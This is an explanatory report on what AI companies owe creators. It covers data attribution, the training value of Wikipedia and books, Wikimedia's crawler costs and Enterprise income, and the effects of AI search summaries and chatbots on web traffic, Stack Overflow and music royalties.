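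*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate which training examples influenced a text that a model has produced. The method adjusts the model towards and away from that text, then checks which training examples the model has become better or worse at predicting. It did better than earlier methods on measures of influence, but the researchers still call the question of which data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem".

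Other researchers are working on speed and accuracy. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents software for running these methods on large language models, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines the errors in methods that follow a model through its training. Better estimates of past influence might still be a poor guide to what data a company should buy. The examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones it should be trained on next, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out.

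Kandpal and Raffel judged many valuation methods too slow for large language models, and thought the faster ones, which compare texts for similarity, were probably not accurate enough to decide anyone's pay. The 2026 work has not changed that. Even with a perfect method, a company would be unsure whom to pay, because most web pages do not identify their author in a form that software can read.

### Wikipedia, books and other sources

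What a whole source adds is easier to measure than what one author adds. Wikipedia is small compared with the rest of the web. Its 5 billion English words would be 0.5% of a trillion-word dataset and 0.05% of one ten times larger. But developers can give it extra weight. Meta's technical paper on Llama 1 reports that Wikipedia, in 20 languages, made up 4.5% of the training mix and that the model was trained on it for more than two passes.

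Google researchers gave T5, an early language model, extra training on Wikipedia and then asked it questions whose answers came from Wikipedia articles. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) reports that the extra training had "virtually no effect". When the researchers trained a model only on Wikipedia, it did far worse, probably because Wikipedia had too little text.

The model's answers improved significantly when the researchers changed the exercise and had it fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences. The editors' work was the same in both exercises, but its value, which had looked small in the first, depended on how Google used it.

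Wang and colleagues tested Wikipedia and four other sources, two of them medical, on a small model with 410 million parameters. For predicting a medical abstract, Wikipedia had a small positive value, well below that of the medical sources. For predicting mathematical text, every source except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value. This suggests that Wikipedia adds a little to many subjects and is most valuable where a company has nothing more specialised. Neither experiment measures what a current model would lose without Wikipedia. The largest AI companies could run that test, but they have little reason to publish a result that might help set a price.

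The evidence on books is just as mixed. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) used "machine unlearning", which alters a finished model to remove what it learned from a source. The model scored 46.7 on a test of common-sense questions after unlearning books, but between 57 and 65 after unlearning any one of seven other sources. Removing books made hardly any difference on a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage.

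But unlearning one kind of data can damage abilities the model didn't learn from that data. Removing code in the programming language C cut the model's score on general-knowledge questions to 5.9, lower than removing books did. The model is unlikely to have learned its general knowledge from C programs, so some of the effect attributed to books may be the same kind of damage.

Meta's internal discussions also give mixed evidence of how much books are worth. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) says that Meta staff described books as the "best resources we can think of" and that its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The court explained that books help a model learn to handle long texts because they are long, consistent and well written. But the authors'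 brief quotes another Meta document about a test of pirated fiction in late 2022, which found the benefit "negligible" and the legal difficulties significant. A few months later, Meta decided to use pirated books anyway.

Meta's lawyers said that one novel adds almost nothing to a model. Based on at least one team's tests, they could have said the same of a whole library of fiction. It is unclear whether the fiction added little or the tests failed to measure what it added, since a test of factual questions would miss most of what a model learns from a novel.

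### Commissioned and synthetic data

AI companies do pay for some writing. After training a model on web data, they train it further on examples they have commissioned, such as a maths problem with a checked solution. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that spending on such data in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train that year's leading models.

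That ratio is probably too high. Zhu and Kang add up the revenue of the main data suppliers, which includes sales of data for experiments and for models that were never released. They compare this with the cost of only the final training runs of six well-known models, leaving out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. But their smaller examples show how much companies may value the right data. A model called SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, needed about $360 of computing and 600 expert examples. At the $100 each that Zhu and Kang assume, the examples would cost $60,000.

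By Kandpal and Raffel's method, $100 would buy about 47,000 words of ordinary text. The expert's example may be worth more to the company than all of it, because the example fills a gap the company has already found in its model. Much of the ordinary text would repeat what the model had learned from other people.

This somewhat weakens the claim of ordinary web authors, because their fair share of a model's earnings is smaller if experts' work accounts for more of its improvement. But commissioned data adds to web text without replacing it. A few hundred examples can teach a model to write database queries only if it can already interpret the questions, which it learned to do from ordinary text.

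Synthetic data, text that an AI model generates for training, comes closer to being a substitute. A company can have one model rewrite web pages more clearly, or train a new model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. If a model generates a million words for $10, a 2,000-word explanation of how mortgages work costs 2 cents, compared with $4 by Kandpal and Raffel's method. At that price, anyone who bases a claim on replacement cost can claim almost nothing.

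That result is odd, because the model can write about mortgages so cheaply only after learning from people who wrote about them. Generating new text doesn't cancel whatever the company owed those people for their work, but it makes the debt harder to trace, especially if a second company trains on the first one's output and never copies the original pages.

Synthetic data works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check many of the answers and discard the wrong ones. A company that can generate and check a million programming exercises has less need for the next answer on a programming forum. But it can't generate an accurate account of what councillors said at last night's meeting unless someone, such as a local reporter, was there.

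## What does Wikipedia give AI companies, and what does it get back?

Nearly 250,000 unpaid editors work on Wikipedia and make 324 changes a minute, according to the New York Times article *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). That comes to about 470,000 changes a day across 65 million articles. AI companies train models on the articles, sometimes giving them more weight than their length alone would give them. Their chatbots also fetch the latest version of a page to answer questions about recent events, such as who won last week's election.

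Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that the site would not let AI edit articles because models still invent facts too often (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). So new and corrected articles still depend on unpaid volunteers.

### Who owns the text?

Volunteers write the articles and settle most disputes among themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation provides the servers, software and legal help, and stays out of decisions about content. It had revenue of $205.4 million in the year to June 2025, 91% of it from donations, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

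Editors keep the copyright in what they write, so the Foundation does not own the text. They publish it under a standard free licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it without asking or paying, on two main conditions. They must give credit, which a link to the article can do, and they must offer any altered version they publish under the same licence. A publisher could sell a $30 book of Wikipedia articles about castles, but could not use copyright to stop a reader from copying those articles and giving them away.

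These conditions apply only to uses that need the copyright owner's permission. Nobody owns the fact that a castle dates from 1290, and American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October 2026 brief that the Foundation asked a federal judge in New York to accept in the copyright case against OpenAI. In the brief, the Foundation says that training a model is probably fair use but that retrieval is not.

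If the court agreed on both points, a company could train on Wikipedia without meeting the licence's conditions. If its chatbot reproduced passages from an article, the company would have to credit Wikipedia and leave those passages free for others to reuse, but it would not have to pay. At the start of November, the judge had not yet decided whether to accept the brief.

### What crawlers cost

The Foundation's complaint about money concerns its servers. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, who work for the Foundation, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth used for downloading pictures, sound and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. They traced most of the growth to programs that collect images for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of 144 million freely licensed files.

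Extra traffic from crawlers leaves the network less room for sudden surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute recording of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. A few of the Foundation's internet connections filled up for about an hour, which made pages load slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say the network should have coped, but crawlers had already taken up some of its spare capacity.

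Crawlers also cost more to serve than readers do, because they more often request articles that nobody has opened recently. When someone opens an article, a nearby data centre keeps a copy in its cache for other readers in the region. If nobody has opened the article for a while, the request goes to one of the Foundation's main data centres, which uses more resources.

Suppose 1,000 readers in one region open the article on a footballer who scored last night. The main data centre may supply it only once, and the cache supplies it the other 999 times. A crawler that copies 1,000 different articles, many of which nobody has looked up lately, may need the main data centre for almost every one.

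Mueller and colleagues found that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests. Per page view, bots therefore made roughly 3.4 times as many of these requests as people did. Search engines and researchers also use bots, so not all of this traffic comes from AI companies.

Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion bot views of Wikipedia in 2025. People have viewed it about 508 million times a day over the past decade, and at that rate bots would make up about a third of all views, close to the engineers' figure. In spring 2026 the Foundation began to limit scrapers, but it could stop only about 30% of abusive requests, according to the New York Times.

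The Wikimedia Foundation spent about $3.1 million on internet hosting in the year to June 2024, almost exactly the same as the year before, according to its audited accounts (2024). That was under 2% of its total spending of $178.6 million. The accounts cover only the first six months of the growth in scraping, so later bills may be higher, but even twice the amount would be a small part of the budget.

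The Foundation is not short of money either. It spent $189.7 million in 2024–25 and finished the year with net assets of $296.6 million, enough to cover about 19 months of spending at that rate. A separate charity, the Wikimedia Endowment, holds further savings.

The hosting bill doesn't include the cost of engineers' time spent finding and blocking problem crawlers, and the Foundation has published no figure for it. The Foundation spent $108.9 million on staff in 2024–25, so scraping could cost more in salaries than in bandwidth without being noticeable in the accounts.

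### What AI companies buy

Wikipedia's text is free, but some companies pay for more convenient access. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, sells fast, high-volume access under a contract that guarantees service quality. A search engine might use it to learn within minutes that a prime minister has resigned, for example, without crawling millions of pages.

Enterprise also saves its customers programming work. Wikipedia pages are designed for people, and software often misreads their tables and references. Enterprise supplies these in a standard format, along with scores that indicate whether an article needs more sources or relies on weak ones.

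In 2024–25 this business earned $8.3 million, two and a half times as much as the year before and 4% of the Foundation's revenue. It cost $4.4 million to run and made its first annual profit, $3.9 million. That covered earlier losses and left a total profit of $646,000 since January 2022. Thirteen organisations used the paid service, including some on a trial or paying in kind.

In January 2026 the Foundation named Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Perplexity as Enterprise customers. Some of them may already have been among the thirteen, because Enterprise lets customers stay anonymous. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, its smaller customers include the search engine Ecosia and Reef Media, which is developing ways to check facts. Enterprise aimed to increase revenue by at least 10% in 2025–26, to about $9.1 million.

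Wales has said that AI companies should pay their "fair share" of the costs they create. The amount depends on which costs are included. The table multiplies three possible cost totals by the bots' shares of traffic. The hosting figure is for 2023–24 and the others are for 2024–25.

| Costs to be shared | Total | If bots pay 35%, their share of page views | If bots pay 65%, their share of the costliest requests |
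|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | $3.1 million | $1.1 million | $2.0 million |
| All technology | $85.8 million | $30 million | $56 million |
| All spending | $189.7 million | $66 million | $123 million |

Only Enterprise's profit can go towards these costs, since the rest of its revenue pays for running the service, but $3.9 million is still more than the whole hosting bill. AI companies as a group already pay enough if they owe only for bandwidth, but far too little if they should help pay for the engineers and software that keep Wikipedia running.

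The lower figures fit what Wales said better. The Foundation would need most of its engineers and lawyers even if every crawler disappeared, so it is hard to call their salaries a cost that AI companies create. A company could still have a duty to support an encyclopedia it depends on, but that duty would be based on what the company gains from Wikipedia rather than on the costs it creates.

The payments also come from the wrong companies. Enterprise customers put less strain on the public site, while companies that scrape it and ignore its limits pay nothing. AI companies as a group can cover the costs they impose on Wikipedia even though the heaviest scrapers contribute nothing.

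### Are people leaving Wikipedia?

Wikipedia could lose more from losing readers than from extra crawlers, because readers become editors and donors. In May 2025 the Foundation noticed unusually high traffic from Brazil and found that it came from bots disguised as people. After improving its detection, it found a decline that the bots had hidden. Human views had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

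The 8% figure does not show how much of the fall AI caused. Young people may look things up on TikTok instead, and the Foundation is now trying to reach them there. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to compare with a group of readers or articles that AI affected less.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses Wikipedia's language editions for such a comparison. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the search results, to everyone in the United States. It did not do the same in Germany and France until 2025. About 40% of visits to the English Wikipedia come from the United States, so the summaries should have reduced its search traffic more than that of the German and French editions.

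They compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles. After the change, the average English article's monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 15.7%. The German average fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. If English traffic had fallen only as fast as German traffic, the English average would have been 3,764, and the actual figure was 5.45% lower. The same comparison with French gave a gap of 4.82%.

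Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. If all of those visits were American, American visits fell by about 13%. The actual fall was probably smaller, because Google introduced the summaries in many other countries later in 2024.

The result depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would otherwise have followed the same path. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how large a separate change in English traffic would have to be to cast doubt on it. The result stays clearly negative if that change is no more than 40% of the largest one they saw before the summaries arrived, or 35% in the comparison with French, which is not a wide margin. A third comparison, with Japanese, gave a fall of 16.5%, which supports the direction of the effect but makes its size less certain. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews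 And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of search visits.

A technical change at Google may also have reduced Wikipedia's traffic at about the same time. According to *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025), people who reached Wikipedia from Google on a phone had to wait for a redirect to its mobile site after the change, which apparently happened in May 2024. Some may have given up before the page loaded. But if the change reached every language at once, it would have slowed German and French readers too, and the comparison between languages would remove most of its effect.

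Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a fall of this size would cost a site funded by advertising between $10.8 million and $37.1 million a year. Wikipedia has no ads, so its direct loss is much smaller. The Foundation's projects receive about 216 billion page views and $187.6 million in donations a year, or 87 cents for every thousand views. At that rate, 1.2 billion lost visits would cost about $1 million a year.

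That is only a rough estimate. Each lost visit may have led to several pages, and American readers may give more than most, but someone looking up a single date is probably unlikely to donate. Donations rose by 7.5% in 2024–25, so the loss of readers had not yet hurt fundraising overall.

A lasting loss of editors would matter more, but there is little evidence of one. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, studied twelve languages from 2021 to the start of 2024. Six, including English, Arabic and Italian, were spoken where people could use ChatGPT, and six, including Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese, were spoken mainly in countries where it was banned or unavailable. The study found no fall in edits or editors after ChatGPT's launch. Views and visitors increased, but by less in the languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT.

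This slower growth might mean that some readers used ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia. But the two groups of languages differ in many other ways, and local news can change traffic a lot. Disguised bots may also have inflated the view counts, since the data come from before the Foundation improved its bot detection.

Totals for a whole language could also hide losses on particular articles. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, therefore looked at popular new articles in English. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write an encyclopedia entry for each title, then measured how similar it was to the real article. If the two were very similar, a reader could presumably get much the same information from ChatGPT.

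In the year after ChatGPT's launch, articles up to six months old that resembled the model's version did worse than the others by about 29,000 views a month. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference could have been due to chance. Among older articles, Lyu and colleagues found a smaller difference in views and no clear difference in edits.

However, the articles that ChatGPT could imitate hardly lost any activity. The gap opened because the other articles gained views and edits. GPT-3.5 had learned from text written up to September 2021, so it could not describe later events. Many of the articles it failed to imitate were probably about recent news, and a busier year for news could have produced some of the gap even if no readers had left for ChatGPT.

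The studies suggest that AI products have taken some of Wikipedia's readers, mostly people looking for quick facts. They do not show that Wikipedia has lost editors too, but editors may take longer to react than readers, and the published comparisons of editing cover only the first year or so after ChatGPT's launch. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which reviews this research, also cites work suggesting that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start editing but raises the standard that other editors expect.

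### Is this enclosure?

Pranay Khattar and Vasilis Kostakis, researchers at Tallinn University of Technology, think AI companies owe volunteers more than a share of the server costs. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) compares the companies' use of Wikipedia to enclosure, the fencing off of shared land for private gain. In their view, volunteers pooled their work on the understanding that nobody could take control of it. AI companies turn that work into closed models and sell access to them, and little of the value returns to Wikipedia. Editors cannot allow public uses of an article while refusing corporate ones. Khattar and Kostakis accept that the companies' use of the work is legal but think it is unfair.

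Defenders of the companies can reply that the comparison fails because villagers who lost their common could no longer graze sheep on it, whereas every Wikipedia article remains where it was after a crawler has copied it. Editors also chose a licence that allows commercial use, although licences that forbid it exist. The Foundation's stated mission is to spread educational material around the world, and a chatbot that gives a farmer correct information from Wikipedia does that, even if the farmer never visits the site.

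As with the programming forum, the complaint would be much stronger if AI answers left Wikipedia short of contributors. The evidence so far shows a modest loss of readers and no clear loss of editors, so it is reasonable to worry about enclosure in the future, but the term doesn't describe Wikipedia's current situation well.

Khattar and Kostakis also say the companies began to pay later than they did. They write that the Foundation started pursuing licensing deals only after the strain on its servers became unsustainable and Wales publicly urged AI companies to pay in November 2025, but Enterprise already had thirteen customers by June of that year.

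Their remedy is a "commons levy" on AI companies that use Wikipedia heavily. They suggest reserving the income for smaller language editions, community governance and support for contributors. They say payment becomes a kind of enclosure only when the terms are secret, a few firms provide most of the money and volunteers have no real say. They would also limit how much of Wikimedia's budget could come from any one company or industry, and seek more money from governments and charities.

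The Foundation already has a similar limit. Since May 2025, it has capped Enterprise's income at 30% of total revenue so that most of the Foundation's money still comes from small donors. If its other income stayed at the 2024–25 level, Enterprise could earn about $84 million a year, ten times its present revenue, before reaching the cap. Unlike the proposed limit, this one would still let a single company provide nearly a third of the budget.

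Khattar and Kostakis do not propose a rate for the levy. A charge of 10 cents per thousand bot page views would have raised about $8.8 million in 2025, slightly more than Enterprise's revenue the year before. A charge of $1 would have raised $88 million from the same traffic, but many bots would have stopped visiting, because a company can download Wikipedia once and keep the copy.

A levy on requests would therefore be a good way to reduce the load on the servers, but it would not charge companies effectively for the value of the text. Under the licence, the Foundation can charge for access to its servers but cannot demand payment from a company that already has a copy. It also offers free downloads of the complete text, called dumps. A levy on the use of the text would need a new law, or a change to the principle that anyone may reuse Wikipedia for free.

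### What editors say, and what they receive

Some editors would oppose such a change because the right to copy Wikipedia also protects them. In a comment on Mueller and colleagues' article, the editor HaeB quoted the Foundation's promise to support copying "regardless of motivation or purpose". If the Foundation put ads on Wikipedia or came under political control, volunteers could copy the whole encyclopedia to another site and continue it there, which is called a fork. Some volunteers on the Spanish edition did this in 2002, partly because they worried about advertising. HaeB thinks the threat of another fork is a major reason Wikipedia still has no ads.

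This gives Wikipedia's editors a bargaining position that YouTube's creators lack. Like creators, they would have to rebuild their audience if they left, but they could take everyone's articles with them, including the work of people who stayed.

HaeB complained about the Foundation as much as the scrapers. The Foundation had offered no public dump of the Commons media files for more than a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request the files one at a time. New rules limited each crawler to 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. At that rate, copying all 144 million files would take nearly six years if the average file were 4 megabytes.

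Birgit Mueller, who co-wrote the article, agreed that a dump might help researchers and developers. She doubted that it would stop commercial scrapers, which tend to use the same tools on every website and already copy pages they could download in other ways.

The same freedom helps rivals that many editors dislike. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grokipedia, an AI-edited encyclopedia that borrows heavily from Wikipedia and has no public history of its edits, according to the New York Times. A rule that let volunteers fork Wikipedia but stopped Musk from copying it would require the Foundation to judge people's motives, which it has promised not to do.

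The Foundation does not pay volunteers for their edits, from Enterprise's income or any other source. It did give $29 million in grants in 2024–25, to affiliated groups, other organisations and some individuals. If it had divided Enterprise's $3.9 million profit equally among its estimated 265,188 volunteers, each would have received about $14.50 for the year. Such a small payment might discourage some of them from editing.

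Editors often object to AI for reasons other than money. The New York Times quotes some who called the idea of using AI on Wikipedia "truly ghastly" or "yuck". HaeB wanted the Foundation to make copying easier rather than charge more for it. These comments come from people who chose to speak up, so they are weak evidence of what a quarter of a million editors want.

Credit would fit the licence better than pay, and Mueller and colleagues consider it important for attracting new volunteers. In its 2026–27 plan, the Wikimedia Foundation says it wants reuse that "drives value back to Wikipedia, not just traffic away". But a link helps recruit volunteers only if people follow it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Wikipedia is already among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, and its search traffic still fell.

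## Do AI products take the audience that creators' income depends on?

Creators complain that AI companies take their audience as well as use their work without paying. Search engines now answer questions that used to send people to websites, chatbots answer questions that people used to take to forums, and AI-made songs and videos compete with creators' work for royalties and advertising. A recipe blog funded by advertising loses all its income from a visit that no longer happens, while Wikipedia loses, on average, less than a tenth of a cent in donations per lost page view.

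### Clicks with and without AI summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When it had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

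But the searches that produced a summary differed from those that didn't. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced one, compared with 60% of those that began with a question word such as "when". Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, but someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have needed to click. Some of the gap in click rates, 8% with a summary and 15% without, may therefore come from the types of search rather than the summaries.

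Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension deleted Google's AI Overviews for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest used Google's conversational AI Mode, but many dropped out. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

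| | Overviews shown | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, if Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks to websites per search, if it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no click to a website, if Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |

The overviews cut clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. On other searches, where the extension changed nothing, the small difference between the groups could easily be chance. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where the first ordinary result lost about half its clicks. Agarwal and Sen have since revised the 38% figure to 39.8% in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. Liu (2026) reports in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that a second randomised experiment also found a fall of about 40%.

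About 42% of searches in the experiment produced an overview, and those searches lost an average of 0.23 clicks each. Every 100 searches therefore led to about 10 fewer clicks, from a total of roughly 63, which is a 15% fall in all visits from Google to websites. A blog that earned $1,000 a month from those visits would lose $150 a month if it were typical, or $380 if every search that led to it produced an overview.

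Some publishers report much larger losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites the music site Stereogum, which blamed the overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These losses are far larger than the average effect of 38%, so the sites were either hit much harder than most or had other problems too. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but Google did not show the overviews to everyone in the United States until two-thirds of the way through that period.

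### Google's reply

Google disputes that its traffic to websites has collapsed. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025) that total clicks were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She argued that people were searching more and that their visits were more valuable because fewer people clicked straight back, but she gave no figures. She has also said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone grabs a quick fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

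The experiment gives little support to the claim about quality. If the overviews had mainly removed bounce clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the time people spent on websites or how often they clicked straight back. People who saw overviews were also no more satisfied with their searches. A bounce still earns money for a site with ads, since the ads have usually loaded before the reader leaves.

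Reid could still be right about the total. People in the experiment did not search more when they saw overviews, but two weeks is too short to detect a habit that grows over years. If the number of searches rose by 18% while clicks per search fell by 15%, Google would send websites about as many visitors as before, though not all to the same ones. Reid wrote that traffic was moving towards forums, videos and podcasts. That shift would help many YouTube creators and hurt a site that explains how to remove wine stains.

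In December 2026 Google began telling website owners how many clicks they receive from its AI features. It says that half of the sites appearing there daily get a higher click-through rate (the percentage of appearances that lead to a click) than they do in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, found that most of the sites he checked did not get a higher rate, though he warns that his sample was not representative. Neither comparison can show how many people would have visited if there had been no AI summary.

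A stronger argument for Google is that hardly any websites have left its AI overviews. Until 2026, a website could stay out of them only by giving up ordinary search traffic. After an order from the UK's competition authority, Google added a setting that removes a site from the overviews without affecting its position in the other results, and made it available to every website on 31 August. Liu looked at 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, which had the most obvious reason to use the setting. A week after it became available to all, the overviews still cited more than 99.5% of these sites, and Liu found no sign that large numbers had left by mid-November.

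This shows that a publisher does worse by opting out alone, but the summaries may still harm publishers. If a gardening site opts out, Google can write its overview from other gardening sites, and most people will still not click. The site loses its link in the summary and regains few of its lost readers. The students who used TikTok while wishing it did not exist were in a similar position.

Chatbots send even fewer visitors to other websites. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, and sites with advertising received a smaller share of the visitors ChatGPT sent than of those Google sent. Much of the difference comes from people using ChatGPT for tasks, such as polishing a letter,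 that would not have led them to a blog anyway.

Changes in how much ChatGPT users search elsewhere are a better sign of lost traffic. Shi and colleagues found that households' weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when they took up ChatGPT, then fell by about 39% of the earlier average after five to seven months. But households chose when to start, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. The researchers therefore also studied February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. They found no clear overall change in ordinary searching among existing users, although households that had searched relatively little cut back by 36%.

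### Why Stack Overflow shrank and Reddit did not

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free, received between 240,000 and 280,000 new questions a month from September 2021 to January 2023. The number began to drop soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and stayed below 180,000 from April 2023, according to *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024).

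*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute for human answers. As in the comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, the estimated effect is how much further activity fell on Stack Overflow than on the others. Looking only at Stack Overflow before and after the launch could mean attributing to ChatGPT a decline that was already under way.

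That early draft put the drop at 15.6%. A later version by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs put it at 25% within six months. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most. This is consistent with ChatGPT being the cause, because models are trained on far more examples of popular languages. The questions people still asked were more complex, which suggests that they took the routine ones to a chatbot.

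Reddit's advice communities did not shrink in the same way. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities, on subjects such as law, money and computer repairs, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. A chatbot can answer a tax question but is a poor substitute for other knitters when someone wants to show their work. The paper compared the number of posts from December 2022 to May 2023 with the number in the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

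The rise in AI-written posts was too small to have kept the totals steady if human posting had fallen by even the 8.3% that an earlier study of Reddit had reported. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts from a later sample, covering 2024 and 2025, through software that detects AI text. The share of AI-written posts had risen by only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby groups.

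They also repeated their comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect, and often found differences as large as those in published studies. For example, Reddit communities where people ask questions out of curiosity lost 18.3% of their posts relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's launch, but they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

The same problem could affect the Stack Overflow estimates. They come from comparing the site with other websites, so they would include the effect of anything else that went wrong only at Stack Overflow, such as unpopular moderation. But the number of new questions had been fairly steady for more than a year before it fell by at least a quarter in a few months. That is too sudden for a slow decline, so ChatGPT probably caused much of the drop, even if the 25% figure is too precise.

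Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers either, so subject matter does not fully explain why Reddit did better than Stack Overflow. They think that people go to Reddit for recognition and shared experience as well as answers. Stack Overflow discourages conversation and closes duplicate questions, so its users gave up less by switching to a chatbot. Google has also helped Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study which found that AI Overviews increased comments by 12% in the communities that Google could index, but did not clearly change the number of posts.

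Stack Overflow doesn't share its advertising income with the people who answer questions, so the company bears the loss of that income. Volunteers lose readers, and perhaps the reputation that helped some of them find jobs. The programmer who gave away her answers in 2012 has her strongest complaint if people stopped visiting the forum, as many did with Stack Overflow.

### When AI-made songs share the royalties

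AI-made work can also reduce creators' pay by competing with them on the same platform. The French music service Deezer reports in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that by July 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that they made up more than half of all new music on peak days. At the start of 2025, it was receiving about 10,000 such tracks a day.

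The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays on the service. Deezer leaves them out of its recommendations, so the share might be higher on a service that promotes them.

When a music service pays everyone from one pool, AI-made songs can lower human musicians' income even if they take only a small share of plays. Suppose a service has $1 million in royalties to distribute each month and its subscribers play 100 million songs. Each play earns one cent, so a singer with 100,000 plays receives $1,000. If AI-made songs then take 3% of those plays, and every human musician loses listeners in proportion, the singer has 97,000 plays and receives $970. If they take 20%, she receives $800.

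The singer loses the same amount even if all her listeners stay. Suppose people leave AI-made piano music on overnight, which raises total plays from 100 million to 125 million. AI songs again have 20% of plays. The pool is still $1 million because subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so each play earns 0.8 cents and her 100,000 plays bring in $800. Only new subscribers or a higher price could make up the difference.

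Someone can upload thousands of songs to Deezer and use software to play them for the royalties. Deezer identified up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent and excluded them from royalty calculations (Deezer, 2026). In the example where AI songs have 3% of plays, excluding that share of them would raise the singer's payment from $970 to about $995. AI music at its present level on Deezer therefore costs musicians very little, provided that the service catches the fraud.

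There is less public evidence about video, and YouTube's payment rules make the effect harder to predict. A creator of long videos gets a share of the revenue from ads on her own videos, so AI-made videos, however many are uploaded, reduce her income only if they attract her viewers or her advertisers' money. Creators of Shorts are paid from a shared pool, but extra views bring extra ads, which enlarge the pool. If AI-made Shorts earn as much ad revenue per view as other Shorts, the payment per view stays the same. YouTube Premium is closer to the music example, because subscribers pay the same price however much they watch.

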